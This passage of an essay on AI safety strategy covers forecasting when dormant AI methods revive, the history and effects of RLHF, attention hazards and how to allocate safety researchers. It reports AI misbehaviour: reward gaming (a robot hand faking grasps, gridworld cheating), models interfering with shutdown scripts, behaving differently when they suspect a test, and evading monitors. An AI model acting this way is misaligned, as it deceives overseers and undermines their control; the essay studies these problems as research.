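The forecasts agree about next year but differ by more than a factor of two over three years. Alexander accepts the general point but treats Lindy's law as an upper limit on the wait, because the number of AI researchers has grown very fast and AI itself will start to help.

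The formula can also be too optimistic. If a particular method can't work, its chance is zero no matter how long anyone waits. Medical papers lost their chance of recognition faster than Lindy's law predicts.

*Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* objects more generally that age alone is a poor basis for a forecast when other time scales are known. How long a play will run, for example, depends on when the reviews come out and how soon its star gets bored. In AI, the equivalents include chip prices and the time it takes to build a data centre. In 2010, 30 years after Fukushima's English paper, the formula would have given convolutional networks a 2/32 ≈ 6% chance of a breakthrough within two years. The breakthrough came in 2012 with AlexNet. One surprise can't refute a 6% forecast, but anyone following graphics cards and the new ImageNet contest had good reason to give a higher probability.

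### Is hype a worse guide than neglect?

Recent forecasts suggest that distrust of hype is a poor reason to look for the next important capability among those that everyone ignores. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions about AI. The public underestimated progress the most, along with superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events. AI experts were also too cautious. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and reading their "six months" as six to 18 months would have worked well.

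Some forecasts badly underestimated AI progress. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics was about 2054. OpenAI solved one, the Navier–Stokes problem in fluid flow, in September 2026 and published a computer-checked proof. Todd had given that a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027. In August 2025, he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. His prediction was higher than most, but AI reached 94% by September 2026.

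Some forecasters did better. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median forecast in one survey was a score of 40% on FrontierMath by the end of 2025, and the result was 40.7%. The same survey was 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking skills. Forecasts of practical effects were also more accurate than forecasts of ability. Most people expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7%. Todd says most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic output yet.

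These scores show that the most hyped technology of the period did even better than most people expected. They are much weaker evidence about whether the most hyped of several rival methods tends to succeed, because the forecasters were predicting the progress of AI in general. The 18 months also fell within a boom. In a similar exercise in the 1980s, people who doubted Japan's Fifth Generation project might have scored well, even though the project had plenty of money and attention.

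Still, neglect is a much worse guide by itself. Only about one in 3,150 neglected papers in engineering and computer science recovered more than slightly. Hype also makes a method more likely to succeed, because it attracts investors' money for the chips, data and engineers the method lacks. Company spending is therefore the place to start when guessing what will be in products next year. That doesn't settle whether safety researchers should work on the same things, since other people may already be doing so.

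### Signs that a revival is near

Several kinds of event preceded the revivals of AI methods and the release of withheld systems. The last column gives the time from each event to the product that followed:

| Sign | Example | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| A missing complement appears | In 2006, a new technique made it easier to train LSTMs on speech | 9 years |
| The method earns money in a niche | By 2019, Google was using a mixture of experts to rank videos; language models followed | About 4 years |
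| Researchers scale it up | Huginn showed in February 2025 that a looped language model could work at 3.5 billion weights | 19 months |
| Staff leave to build it elsewhere | Two of Meena's creators left Google in 2021 to start Character.AI | About a year |
| It wins a large public contest | AlexNet won the 2012 ImageNet contest | 7 months |
| Journalists report that a leading company uses it | The Information described Astra's design | 2 days |

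The clearer signs came later, and by the time the evidence was strong enough to convince most people, too little time remained for a safety project that takes years. The earlier signs are easy to misread, as deep belief networks and capsules showed. The table also includes only successes.

Published papers offer weaker signs, but researchers have counted them more systematically. Patents are one. Van Raan (2016), in *Sleeping Beauties Cited in Patents*, found that patents cite 29% of the sleeping beauties in engineering and computer science, compared with about 4% of all papers. A patent citation is therefore about seven times as common among sleeping beauties. If it were equally informative about papers that are still neglected, it would raise a paper's chance of taking off from one in 3,150 to about

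7.25 / 3,150 ≈ 1 in 430

That is a real improvement, but there would still be more than 400 false alarms for each success. The calculation is also rough. It exaggerates the value of a patent citation because many of those patents appeared after the paper had taken off. But patents probably cite fewer than 4% of neglected papers, which would make a citation a stronger sign.

Patent citations have become an earlier sign that neglected research may be useful. Van Raan and Winnink studied medical papers that scientists had neglected for at least five years and that patents cited at some point. In the 1980s, about a quarter of these papers had a patent citation within those five years, compared with 70% to 80% by the 2000s. Inventors may be finding useful work before other scientists do, although part of the change comes from growth in the number of patents.

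A slow rise in citations is another possible sign. Van Raan and Winnink found that citations to sleeping beauties rose slowly on average before they jumped. They studied only papers that had already succeeded, so their result doesn't show how often a small rise isn't followed by a jump. Van Raan also found that the number of citations a sleeping beauty received during its neglected years didn't predict its later impact, so being completely ignored isn't a worse sign of a sleeping beauty's eventual importance than being mostly ignored.

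Interest from another field is promising too, because it may mean that someone has found a use the work's inventors didn't have in mind. But the figures from Ke and colleagues cover a paper's whole life, and most of the citations probably came after the revival had begun.

All of these signs depend on people publishing their work. Anyone could read about Huginn in 2025 and suspect that looped models were coming, but an outsider couldn't have learned from papers and patents that OpenAI was already training one.

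## Does safety work done before deployment help, and can it backfire?

Some alignment research from 2017 still helps train the leading chatbots of 2026, while other work from that year remains useful mainly as a set of good questions. Learning from human preferences, the method that lasted best, also helped turn language models into a mass-market product. Its critics say safety researchers sped up a race they themselves considered dangerous.

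### Learning from human preferences

It is easy to recognise a backflip but hard to write a formula that rewards one. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, taught a simulated robot to do backflips by showing people pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and asking which was better. A neural network called a reward model learned to predict the answers, and the robot practised whatever the reward model scored highly. If clips A and B have scores of a and b, the reward model predicts that a person will prefer A with probability

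P = eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ)

If the reward model gives option A a score of 2 and option B a score of 1, it predicts a 73% chance that a person will prefer A. When people's choices differ from the predictions, training adjusts the reward model. The formula for these predictions dates from 1952. Other researchers had trained machines on human ratings before Christiano and colleagues did, but only on much simpler tasks. Christiano and colleagues needed human feedback on less than 1% of their agents' interactions, and teaching an agent to do a backflip took about an hour of human time.

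The design assumed an agent that starts with almost no knowledge and learns by acting in a game or a simulated body. Christiano (2023) recalls in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* that he also tried the method on an LSTM language model in 2017, but the result didn't look good enough to scale up.

Models now start with what they learned from a huge amount of text, people compare written answers instead of clips, and other AI models do some of the comparing. But training on comparisons, now called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), is still a standard part of post-training. The method carried over because it only requires two outputs that someone can compare, whatever system produced them.

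One early failure also carried over to chatbots. OpenAI reported in 2017 that a simulated robot hand had learned to hover between the camera and an object so that it only appeared to grasp the object. A chatbot that learns to give convincing wrong answers has the same problem, because the training rewards whatever looks good to the judge.

Christiano's plans for the next step went less well. He intended RLHF to lead to methods in which AI systems help people judge work that people can't judge well alone, for instance by having two models debate. He expected these methods to start giving interesting results on a mid-sized version of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, but later concluded that he had underestimated the required size by a factor of about 100. He considers this the best argument that his early work made little difference, since he could have spent those years on something that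 worked at a smaller scale.

### Small games and ideal agents

In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, also from 2017, Jan Leike and colleagues at DeepMind built eight small games to test whether an agent behaves safely. The agent saw one score, while a second, hidden score measured what the testers actually wanted. In one game, the agent was supposed to water tomatoes but could put a bucket on its head instead, which made every tomato look watered. In another, a supervisor punished the agent for taking a shortcut but was absent half the time. Two leading learning algorithms did well on the visible score in these games but badly on the hidden one.

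The games were designed for an agent that knows only its reward, so it had no way of learning that using the bucket was cheating. A language model can understand an instruction to water tomatoes, and it may also recognise a well-known test. The games are therefore of little use for testing the models of 2026, but the questions behind them are still good. OpenAI checks how often Astra suspects that it is in a test because of the same concern as in the absent supervisor game, that a system may behave differently when it thinks nobody is watching.

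Theorists at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) made fewer assumptions about how engineers would build AI but stronger ones about how it would behave, mostly studying ideal agents that pursue a fixed goal as well as possible. In *What just happened?*, Ngo (2026) recalls that MIRI's Nate Soares described the work in 2015 as looking for what researchers still couldn't solve if the problem were far easier.

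An off switch is one such problem. Suppose an agent gets 10 points for finishing a task and none if people switch it off, and there is a 20% chance they will try. Leaving the switch alone is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8 points on average, while disabling it is worth 10. The designers could also give the agent 10 points for being switched off, which removes its reason to disable the switch. But then it has no reason to keep the switch working, and if they offer 11 points it will try to get itself switched off. Soares and colleagues analysed ideas like this in *Corrigibility* (2015) and found none that met all of their requirements.

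Nobody writes a formula like this into a language model, so the theorems don't apply directly. Developers instead train models to accept correction and test whether they do. In 2025, Palisade Research reported that some language models had interfered with a script that was about to shut them down. Researchers had learned from the theory to look for this behavior, but not how to prevent it.

Ngo, formerly of DeepMind and OpenAI, thinks the best of this theory is making very important progress and could help align neural networks. Samuel Marks, who leads an Anthropic team that works on supervising AI systems, replied in the discussion of Ngo's essay that Ngo was probably overconfident in his ability to recognise progress. Their disagreement is hard to settle without a system to try the theory on.

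### Why work on current systems

Experiments on real systems can show researchers that they are wrong. Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside neural networks, had put a lot of effort into sparse autoencoders, which are additional networks trained to split a model's internal numbers into separate concepts. In 2025 the team tested sparse autoencoders on a practical task, spotting harmful intent in users' requests, and found that simple linear probes did better. The team then cut back its work on them.

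Guesses about future systems don't get corrected this way. Ngo says that around 2018, the few people at DeepMind who thought seriously about human-level AI believed it would need some kind of body. One team worked on a huge virtual world where agents would hunt and eat one another, but Ngo doesn't think anything came of it. He and two colleagues on the safety team trained game characters to follow instructions, an approach that language models then overtook.

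By December 2025, DeepMind's interpretability team had given up on fully reverse-engineering neural networks. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) explain that they now try to solve safety problems directly, choose problems that suit their skills and measure progress by experiment. Neel Nanda said in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, that Anthropic's study of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had influenced him. When researchers in that study suppressed the internal activity associated with the model suspecting it was being tested, the model misbehaved more often.

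A year later, on 3 December 2026, Lindsey (2026) announced a similar change at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*. Over the past year, the interpretability team had moved away from its long-term aim of fully understanding how models work. It now favours research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months, along with some new basic research. A complete account of a model's workings had proved difficult, while safety teams needed help straight away. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so monitors that read only text may miss more. Anthropic also had real incidents to investigate, including attacks on outside computer systems, and often needed to know what a model had been "thinking" when it acted.

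One of the tools behind the change translates a model's internal numbers into English. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one copy of a model to describe the numbers in words and a second copy to recover the numbers from the description, with a higher reward for more accurate recovery. When Anthropic checked Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions showed cases in which the model thought it was being tested but didn't write that down.

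The training rewards descriptions that let the second copy recover the numbers and doesn't directly reward truth, so the team checked its findings by other methods. Lindsey reports that tools of this kind are now the basis for monitors that Anthropic runs on its products, though they aren't yet reliable enough to be the main defence. Even so, a seven-month-old method was already in daily use, far sooner than anything that came out of the off-switch problem.

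### Work that takes longer than 18 months

Some projects consist of steps that people have to do in order. If S is the number of years those steps take, W is the person-years of other work and n is the number of researchers, the project takes about

T = S + W/n

If a project needs four years of work that must be done in sequence (S = 4) and 20 researcher-years of work that can be divided among people (W = 20), ten researchers need six years and a hundred need 4.2. A company that hires a hundred people when a dangerous product appears still has to wait more than four years. A team that insists on results within 18 months will never start such a project unless the early steps are useful by themselves.

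Amodei once made the long-term case himself, writing of a "tantalizing possibility" that researchers could understand the inner workings of AI before it becomes overwhelmingly powerful. That goal may be closer than Anthropic's change of plan suggests. Early studies of one image network found almost no neurons with a clear meaning in its last layer. Many researchers, including Nick Cammarata, had concluded that networks combine unrelated concepts in the same neurons when they run out of neurons. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata instead blames weak tools and flaws in that network's design. After ordinary improvements to the design, he finds, at least 99% of the neurons in that layer are easy to interpret. Cammarata works for Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability, and calls the essay a working hypothesis. If he is right, the two large teams gave up their long-term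 aim partly because of a misreading.

Work on current systems can also fail to carry over. Steven Byrnes, who wants researchers to prepare early for brain-like AI, argues in *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* that language models behave fairly well because they learned by imitating people. A brain-like AI would instead learn from a reward function that programmers have to write, and nobody knows what to put in it. If he is right about what comes next, a safety method that depends on imitation could work on every model now on sale and still be useless for brain-like AI.

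Researchers can partly avoid the choice by building a small prototype, which lets them test a guess about a future system. The 2017 backflip was a prototype of a method years away from any product, and the continuous-thought model in *Ulterior Motives* let researchers test a monitor for a kind of reasoning that no company yet sold. A prototype can still mislead people about scale, as Christiano's plans for debate did, so it is safest for questions whose answers don't depend on how capable the system is. Nobody knows in advance which questions those are, but testing models of several sizes helps researchers find out.

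Marks gives another reason to start with simple methods. If researchers had skipped RLHF and gone straight to debate, they wouldn't have known whether any improvement came from the debate or just from the human judgements that both methods use.

### How RLHF reached ChatGPT

After 2017, OpenAI's safety researchers adapted the method from robots to text. Geoffrey Irving, who joined in 2017, built a larger team, which finished its first language model project in 2019. Christiano then took over and refined the method until it seemed ready for products. Some of his colleagues began applying it to OpenAI's commercial models, and in January 2022 the company made the result, InstructGPT, the default for its paying customers, after a dormancy period of about four and a half years.

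GPT-3 had learned to continue text, so it might respond to a question with more questions, whereas InstructGPT tried to answer it. According to Ngo, OpenAI's evaluators preferred answers from an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion weights to those from a GPT-3 with 175 billion.

A second project that led to ChatGPT was WebGPT, which let a model look things up online. John Schulman, one of OpenAI's founders, was working on it in 2021. Ngo remembers Schulman presenting it as alignment work, arguing that a model that can look things up will be more honest, and several researchers who cared about alignment joined him. Someone close to the team described ChatGPT to Ngo as "WebGPT minus the Web". ChatGPT kept the question-and-answer format and the RLHF but dropped the unreliable browsing.

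The wish to do safety research also encouraged OpenAI to build bigger models. Irving has said that his team struggled to get language models to follow instructions and decided to make the models stronger. Ngo adds that Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, justified larger models partly by saying they would help alignment research. Christiano apparently opposed that strategy inside the company. He thinks the best case against safety researchers is that they helped train large language models at all, and he thinks RLHF did less harm.

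### Did it speed up AI?

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, made the critics' case in early 2023 in the comments on Christiano's essay. He thought RLHF was the main difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT had set off an arms race between Google and Microsoft. He estimated that ChatGPT had led to roughly $10 billion of extra investment and guessed that it had brought powerful AI forward by 8 to 16 weeks. Since he attributed at least half of that effect to RLHF, its share would be at least 4 to 8 weeks.

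Christiano estimated the effect of releasing ChatGPT at one to four weeks, and of his own work from 2017 to 2020 at a few days. He thinks ChatGPT succeeded mainly because it was free and easy to use when most people didn't realise how good language models had become. He also thinks that training a model to imitate good conversations would have worked nearly as well, and that someone would have developed RLHF once it was worth money. Many earlier papers on learning from human ratings support that last point. Habryka replied that in 2022 no company focused on capabilities had built its own RLHF system, apart from Anthropic, whose founders came from OpenAI. DeepMind had one, but Irving led that work after moving there.

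All of these estimates are guesses. Even Habryka's is a matter of months, which isn't negligible compared with Anthropic's six-week delay in November 2026.

Some evidence comes from comparing two OpenAI models. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 to imitate answers that people rated highly, and trained its successor, text-davinci-003, with full RLHF. Christiano saw only modest differences between them, while another commenter found ChatGPT far better at conversation than the older model. The successor may also have had different pretraining, so even a large difference would be weak evidence of RLHF's effect.

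In February 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, threatened and insulted some of its users, and Habryka called it economically unviable. It seemed to show what happens without RLHF, but the final stage of its training, reportedly imitation alone, was apparently done badly. Another participant in the discussion pointed out that Sydney repeated itself in a way earlier models without RLHF did not.

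One commenter suggested that RLHF does more to prevent a chatbot's terrible answers than to improve its good ones. That would reconcile much of the evidence. Google held back LaMDA, a fluent chatbot without RLHF, partly for fear of embarrassment. If RLHF mainly prevents embarrassing answers, it removed one obstacle to releasing chatbots, even if it made them only slightly more capable. But Character.AI, whose founders hadn't come from alignment research, released its chatbots to the public before ChatGPT came out, so public chatbots were coming anyway.

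The defence also depends on the work improving safety. Marks thinks current AI systems could do a lot of damage but mostly refrain from it, so a world with equally capable models and no alignment research might be much worse. But companies can't easily sell a model that misbehaves constantly, so they would have fixed the most obvious problems themselves. Alignment researchers who solve a commercial problem early may therefore add little safety, while the product arrives sooner. This objection is weaker for problems that customers don't notice, such as a model that behaves well only when it suspects a test.

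Christiano also argues that progress now prevents a more sudden jump later. If nobody had used RLHF, he says, people would have underestimated language models for longer and then caught up in a rush. Ngo answers that this reasoning can justify speeding up anything, because one can always name some other limit that will slow progress later. Marks, who defends Christiano on most points, also finds this argument weak in retrospect.

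Better evidence would come from training the same base model twice, once by imitation and once by RLHF, with equal effort and spending. If users stayed with both versions and the imitation version rarely caused scandals, Christiano would be right that RLHF was a minor part of ChatGPT's success. If companies' internal records showed that teams with no ties to alignment researchers were already building RLHF systems before ChatGPT, that would support his claim that RLHF was coming anyway. To judge the safety benefit, researchers could compare the two versions on harms that users don't notice.

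The evidence suggests that RLHF brought chatbots to market sooner, probably by weeks or months, and also made them easier to control. Whether this was good overall depends on what people did with the safer models, and Ngo isn't confident that speeding up AI was bad for the world. He mainly objects that researchers who had promised to put safety first kept finding reasons to do what their companies wanted.

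### Attention hazards

According to Christiano, ChatGPT mattered because it made people notice an ability that already existed. A warning can likewise make people notice a danger. In *Information Hazards* (2011), the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this an attention hazard, because drawing attention to an idea can increase risk even if the idea is already public. Someone who wants to cause harm has many possibilities to consider and little time to investigate them, so experts who publicly worry about one of them help that person narrow the search.

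Al-Qaeda provides a documented case of warnings drawing attention to a danger. In late 2001 the reporter Alan Cullison bought a computer in Kabul that the group's leaders had used. It contained a 1999 memo in which Ayman al-Zawahiri, later the group's leader, wrote that al-Qaeda had become aware of chemical and biological weapons only because its enemies kept expressing concern about how easily people could make them. The group then started a small programme, which is not known to have produced a usable weapon.

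The memo is one man's account. Al-Qaeda had tried to buy nuclear material earlier in the 1990s, so the warnings probably redirected an existing interest. The warnings also helped persuade governments to prepare for such attacks. A warning can therefore be worth giving even if it has some influence on would-be attackers.

How much danger a warning adds depends on what else people need before they can use the capability. If they need a giant data centre, only a few companies can use it, and their researchers probably read the same papers already, so the warning adds little. The danger is greatest when people only need to notice the capability, as was nearly the case with the wheeled suitcase by 1970. The same would be true of an AI ability that anyone could get out of a model already on sale.

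Companies can also learn from a warning that they are falling behind. When Irving moved from OpenAI to DeepMind, he urged his new colleagues to take language models more seriously, according to Sebastian Mallaby's book *The Infinity Machine*, which Ngo quotes. He couldn't tell them directly that OpenAI had built models more than ten times as large as its published ones, but they understood that they were in a race. DeepMind started work on its first large language model in 2020.

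### Ways to lower the risk

Researchers can publish less to avoid helping others build more capable AI. MIRI at one point kept its research private by default for this reason. Ngo also reports that a researcher known as Janus knew how to prompt a model for a chain of thought more than a year before the technique became widely known, and didn't publicise it. Other people discovered it anyway, so keeping quiet can't have delayed its spread by more than that.

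Withholding ideas that could advance capabilities can hurt the researchers who do it. Jan Kulveit, of the Alignment of Complex Systems group in Prague, says in the same discussion that his group thought of several ways to make language models more capable in early 2023 and wrote none of them up. Researchers get no credit for papers they don't write, and for several years the group had trouble getting funding and keeping staff. Another commenter suggested publishing a hash, a short code computed from a document, which would let the group prove later what it had known. But someone would still have to write the document, and many people have ideas that they never manage to make work.

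Marks points out that secrecy is also bad for science because outsiders can't check the results. He publishes less than he used to, partly because some of his work would reveal how Anthropic trains its models or make competitors' products more valuable. Outsiders can't tell whether work is withheld for reasons like these or to protect the public, so secrecy can hide the wrong motive.

Another practice is to tell developers first. People who find flaws in software often give the maker time to fix them before publishing, and Google's Project Zero usually allows 90 days. A safety researcher who discovers that a model on sale has a dangerous ability could do the same. The practice suits dormant methods less well, because there may be no developer to tell, and if there is one, the warning may give it a product idea. A researcher who told one AI company that looping layers can hide a model's reasoning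 would also be telling it that looping layers works. Telling every developer at once avoids favouring one of them, but it comes close to publishing. A useful test, which Marks applies to his own work, is whether he would be glad if all AI developers knew about it. If he would be glad only if his own company knew, the work may be mainly about beating competitors.

Finally, researchers can study how to detect a capability rather than how to improve it. A team could build the smallest model that shows the behaviour, train a monitor on it and leave out anything that makes the model better at useful tasks. RLHF could not have met this condition, since making models more useful was part of its purpose. However, the results are harder to sell, so companies have less reason to pay for them, and a monitor tested only on a tiny model may fail on a large one. Detection research can also still help improve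 capabilities. For example, engineers can use a test of how much a model can do without writing out its reasoning to check whether a new design has improved that ability. If a developer trains a model until a published monitor stops raising alarms, the model may have learned to evade the monitor rather than to stop the behaviour. The monitor's makers could keep some of its details secret to prevent this, but outsiders would then find it harder to check that it works.

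## How should effort be divided between dormant and widely used capabilities?

Almost all alignment researchers work on language models like those already on sale. Simple arithmetic suggests that a few per cent of them should work on capabilities that nobody sells yet. That figure depends heavily on how likely a capability is to come into use, and on how much of the early work would still apply when it does.

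### How researchers divide their effort now

Nobody keeps an official count of people working on AI safety. In *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, McAleese (2025) listed the field's organisations and estimated that they had about 600 full-time equivalents in technical work and another 500 in policy and related work. The technical workforce had grown by about 21% a year. McAleese guessed the numbers from team pages, LinkedIn profiles and published research. One commenter noticed that the new edition had raised the estimates for past years, and suggested that the true total might be 50% to 100% higher. That would put the technical workforce at 900 to 1,200, so 1,000 is a reasonable round figure.

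Totals vary with the definition used. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) counts more than 500 people working "in some sense" on just one activity, training current models to behave better. That figure includes the post-training teams at most AI companies, whose work also makes the models more useful. Yet at each of the five large companies the review compares, safety staff made up less than 5% of employees.

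Very few people work on possible successors to language models. McAleese lists one person, Steven Byrnes, under brain-like AI, and has no category for AI that keeps learning after release. About eight people work on agent foundations, the theory of ideal agents that MIRI used to study, counting only organisations that are still operating.

Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used a language model to sort 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences. Safety papers rose from 0.5% of the total in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025, while agent foundations fell from 17.6% of the safety papers to 0.6%. In absolute numbers, that is roughly six papers in 2020 and eight in 2025. The theorists kept publishing at about the same rate, and a crowd of other researchers arrived around them. (Much of this theory appears on internet forums, which a count of conference papers leaves out.)

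In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes guesses, without a survey, that "probably >95%" of people in alignment, safety and governance expect language models to develop smoothly into superintelligence. He adds that many of them agree, when asked, that a new method might come along, but answer every other question as though it won't. The staff counts are consistent with his guess but don't confirm it, because someone who expects a new method might still study language models, which already exist and can be tested.

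### A timing rule from cryptography

Cryptographers have faced a similar choice for years. A large enough quantum computer, which uses quantum physics to do certain calculations much faster, could break the encryption that protects most internet traffic, but nobody is known to have built one that large. *Cybersecurity in an era with quantum computers* (Mosca, 2015) argued that organisations should change their encryption before anyone does. Those whose data must stay secret for a long time should change even sooner, because an attacker can copy encrypted files now and read them once the machine exists.

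People now call his timing rule Mosca's inequality. An organisation should act if

X + Y > Z

where X is the number of years its data must stay secret, Y is how long it needs to change its encryption, and Z is how long until someone has the machine. Suppose that a hospital must keep records secret for ten years, needs five years to switch, and expects the machine in twelve. Since 10 + 5 is more than 12, it is already late. Records that it encrypts with the old method in the last three years of the switch will become readable while they are still supposed to be secret.

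*A Scenario-Based Evaluation of CRQC+AI Vulnerability Spectrum for TLS 1.3 Cryptographic Dependencies* (2026) points out that the same rule gives different users different answers. A bank and a power station, for example, keep secrets for different lengths of time and replace their equipment at different speeds. Target dates for finishing also vary, from 2029 for Google to 2034 for the G7 countries and 2035 for Britain's cyber security agency, according to TechRadar's *The quantum countdown*.

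The switch can take longer than the research. *Quantum Horizon* (2026) applies the rule to the cryptocurrencies Bitcoin and Ethereum, for which replacement methods have been official standards since 2024. If the two networks start promptly, they finish around 2029 to 2031, years before even an optimistic date for the machine. In the scenarios it tests, they are at risk only if they wait until about 2033 to start and the machine comes early. The most likely cause of such a delay is disagreement among the people who run the networks.

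For alignment, the rule needs different terms:

R + A > D

Here R is the research time needed to produce a safeguard, A is the time companies need to adopt it, and D is the remaining dormancy, or the time until the capability comes into use. If the lead time, R + A, exceeds D, researchers should start now. Mosca's X, the secrecy period, has no close counterpart because an AI system usually does its harm after people start using it. Research time takes its place because most safeguards for dormant capabilities don't exist yet, whereas quantum-safe encryption does.

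Latent reasoning is an example of how the rule would have worked. Huginn, a looped language model, appeared in February 2025, 19 months before OpenAI released Astra. If a reliable monitor for hidden reasoning takes two years to invent and one to adopt, the lead time is 36 months. A team that began when the Huginn paper appeared would therefore have finished 17 months after Astra's release. It should still have begun then, because waiting would have delayed the monitor further.

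Cryptographers knew which calculations a quantum computer would speed up, so they could design a defence long before anyone built the machine. Alignment researchers who design safeguards for an early AI method lack this advantage, because they have to guess what the finished system will look like.

### When nobody knows the date

Mosca's inequality needs a value for Z, and nobody has a reliable one. *Cost of Delay for Post-Quantum Migration* (2026) describes the inequality as a yes-or-no rule that rests on a single estimate. *GAUGE* (2026) treats the date as uncertain and the decision as a repeated choice between acting and waiting a little longer. Its best policy is to act once the probability of an early arrival passes a threshold. If the date is known, this policy reduces to Mosca's rule.

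Lindy's law gives a rough probability for a dormant AI method. If it has already waited a years, the chance that it arrives within the next t years is t/(a + t). With a lead time of three years, the chance that it arrives too soon is

3 / (6 + 3) ≈ 33%

for a method that has been dormant for six years, and

3 / (30 + 3) ≈ 9%

for one that has been dormant for thirty.

These percentages also help estimate how much unprotected use a delay would add. Suppose a team starts its three-year project a month late. If the capability comes into use within about three years, people will use it for an extra month without the safeguard. If it comes into use later, the delay does no harm. On average, a month's delay adds about ten days of unprotected use for the six-year method and just under three days for the thirty-year one. For a capability already in use, it adds the whole month.

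A researcher who knows more than the method's age should adjust the result.

### What one more researcher is worth

A high chance of early arrival doesn't tell a funder how many people to hire. That also depends on how many are already working on the problem, because the first few researchers usually take the most promising ideas. One simple way to represent this is to assume logarithmic returns, which means that each doubling of the workforce adds the same amount of safety. Going from 10 people to 20 then helps as much as going from 500 to 1,000. The value of n people's work is proportional to p × s × c × ln(n), and one more researcher is worth approximately

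p × s × c / n

where

- p is the chance that the capability comes into use before a safeguard would be ready
- s is the severity of the harm that the work could prevent
- c is the carry-over, the share of the work that still applies to the system people finally use
- n is the number of people already working on it

The following numbers are invented. Suppose that 1,000 people work on a capability in use, for which p and c are both 1, and that ten people work on a dormant capability of equal severity. One more researcher is worth s/1,000 on the first and p × s × c/10 on the second. The dormant capability is the better choice if

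p × c > 10 / 1,000 = 1%

This threshold is low. A method that has been dormant for thirty years has a p of about 9%. If half of the work would carry over, p × c is 4.5%, and the next researcher would do 4.5 times as much good working on that method as on the capability in use.

The advantage shrinks as people join the dormant team, and disappears when that team reaches 4.5% of the other team's size, or about 45 people. So even a calculation that strongly favours the dormant capability for the next hire justifies moving only a few dozen people out of a thousand.

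No one has shown that safety research follows the logarithm assumed here. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), an economic analysis of how fast companies should develop AI, also assumes diminishing returns in its main scenario, and notes that nobody has measured how much protection a month of safety research provides. Without diminishing returns, team size wouldn't matter, and the capability in use would always take priority at equal severity because p × c can't be more than 1. The case for dormant capabilities therefore depends on the thousandth researcher on current systems being much less useful than the tenth. There is reason to doubt this if companies still have too few people to monitor the models they already run.

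### What reverses the result

Without a prototype to experiment on, researchers have to reason about a system they can't test, and carry-over can be much lower. If it is 5% instead of 50%, the thirty-year method's p × c drops from 4.5% to 0.45%, and the next researcher should work on the capability in use.

The formula also works poorly for very small teams. Taken literally, it makes the first person on any topic infinitely valuable, which would justify hiring someone to work on anything. Real projects often need several people before they produce a result. If building a prototype takes 20 people and a team has ten, an eleventh may add almost nothing, so a funder has to pay for ten more or none.

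The threshold for p × c is inversely proportional to the harm the dormant capability could do. If it could do only a tenth as much harm as the capability in use, p × c has to exceed 10%. Conversely, a small chance of something much worse than today's problems can justify a sizeable team.

Having many rival candidates can weaken the case just as much. Suppose there is a 33% chance that one of 50 equally promising methods comes into use in time. Each has a p of 0.67%, which is below the 1% bar even if all the work carries over. Such low odds seem to be usual, judging by scientific papers. Only about one in 430 neglected papers in engineering and computer science takes off, even among those cited by a patent. Researchers can avoid this problem by working on something that applies to all 50 methods, such as a test of what a system can do whatever its design, which brings p back up to 33%.

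People who study current systems may also be helping with the dormant one without meaning to. If 5% of what the 1,000 researchers learn applies to the dormant capability, it already has the equivalent of 60 people working on it:

10 + (5% × 1,000) = 60

The bar then rises from 1% to about 6%. Counting only the specialists can make a topic look more neglected than it is.

### Three candidates

The table applies the formula to two capabilities that aren't yet on general sale and to the models that companies are withholding. All the inputs are guesses, and severity is the same throughout. The last column gives the team size at which adding one researcher would be worth as much as adding one to work on current systems, assuming 1,000 people work on current systems.

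| Candidate | Chance of use before a safeguard is ready | Carry-over | Break-even team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning continually after deployment | 50% | 30% | 150 |
| Brain-like learning algorithms | 3% | 20% | 7 |
| Strong models withheld from sale | 100% | 90% | 900 |

**Continual learning.** A language model can save notes and reread old conversations, but its weights usually stop changing when its developer finishes training it. Patel considers this inability to learn on the job a main reason firms haven't replaced office workers with AI. As of December 2026, no leading company appears to sell a general language model that updates its weights from each customer's work, though one could be using such a model internally. One major obstacle, known since the late 1980s, is that a neural network tends to overwrite old knowledge when it learns something new.

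Continual learning would weaken most of today's safety checks. A developer tests a model before releasing it, but after a month of learning, 10,000 customers would have 10,000 different models. A monitor that reads a model's internal numbers might also stop working as those numbers shift. Byrnes's *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* treats continual learning as an unresolved obstacle to relying on interpretability.

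Researchers could study much of this now by planting a fault in a downloadable model, training a monitor to catch it, training the model on new tasks for several more months, and then checking whether the monitor still works. The details would depend on how companies eventually make their models learn, so the estimate of 30% carry-over may be too high or too low.

The chance of early arrival is harder to estimate. Counting from 1989, Lindy's law gives 3/(37 + 3), or 7.5%, which puts the break-even team at about 22. But companies could earn a lot from an AI worker that learned on the job, and they now have the money and chips to try many approaches. That makes 50% a more plausible guess, which raises the break-even team to 150.

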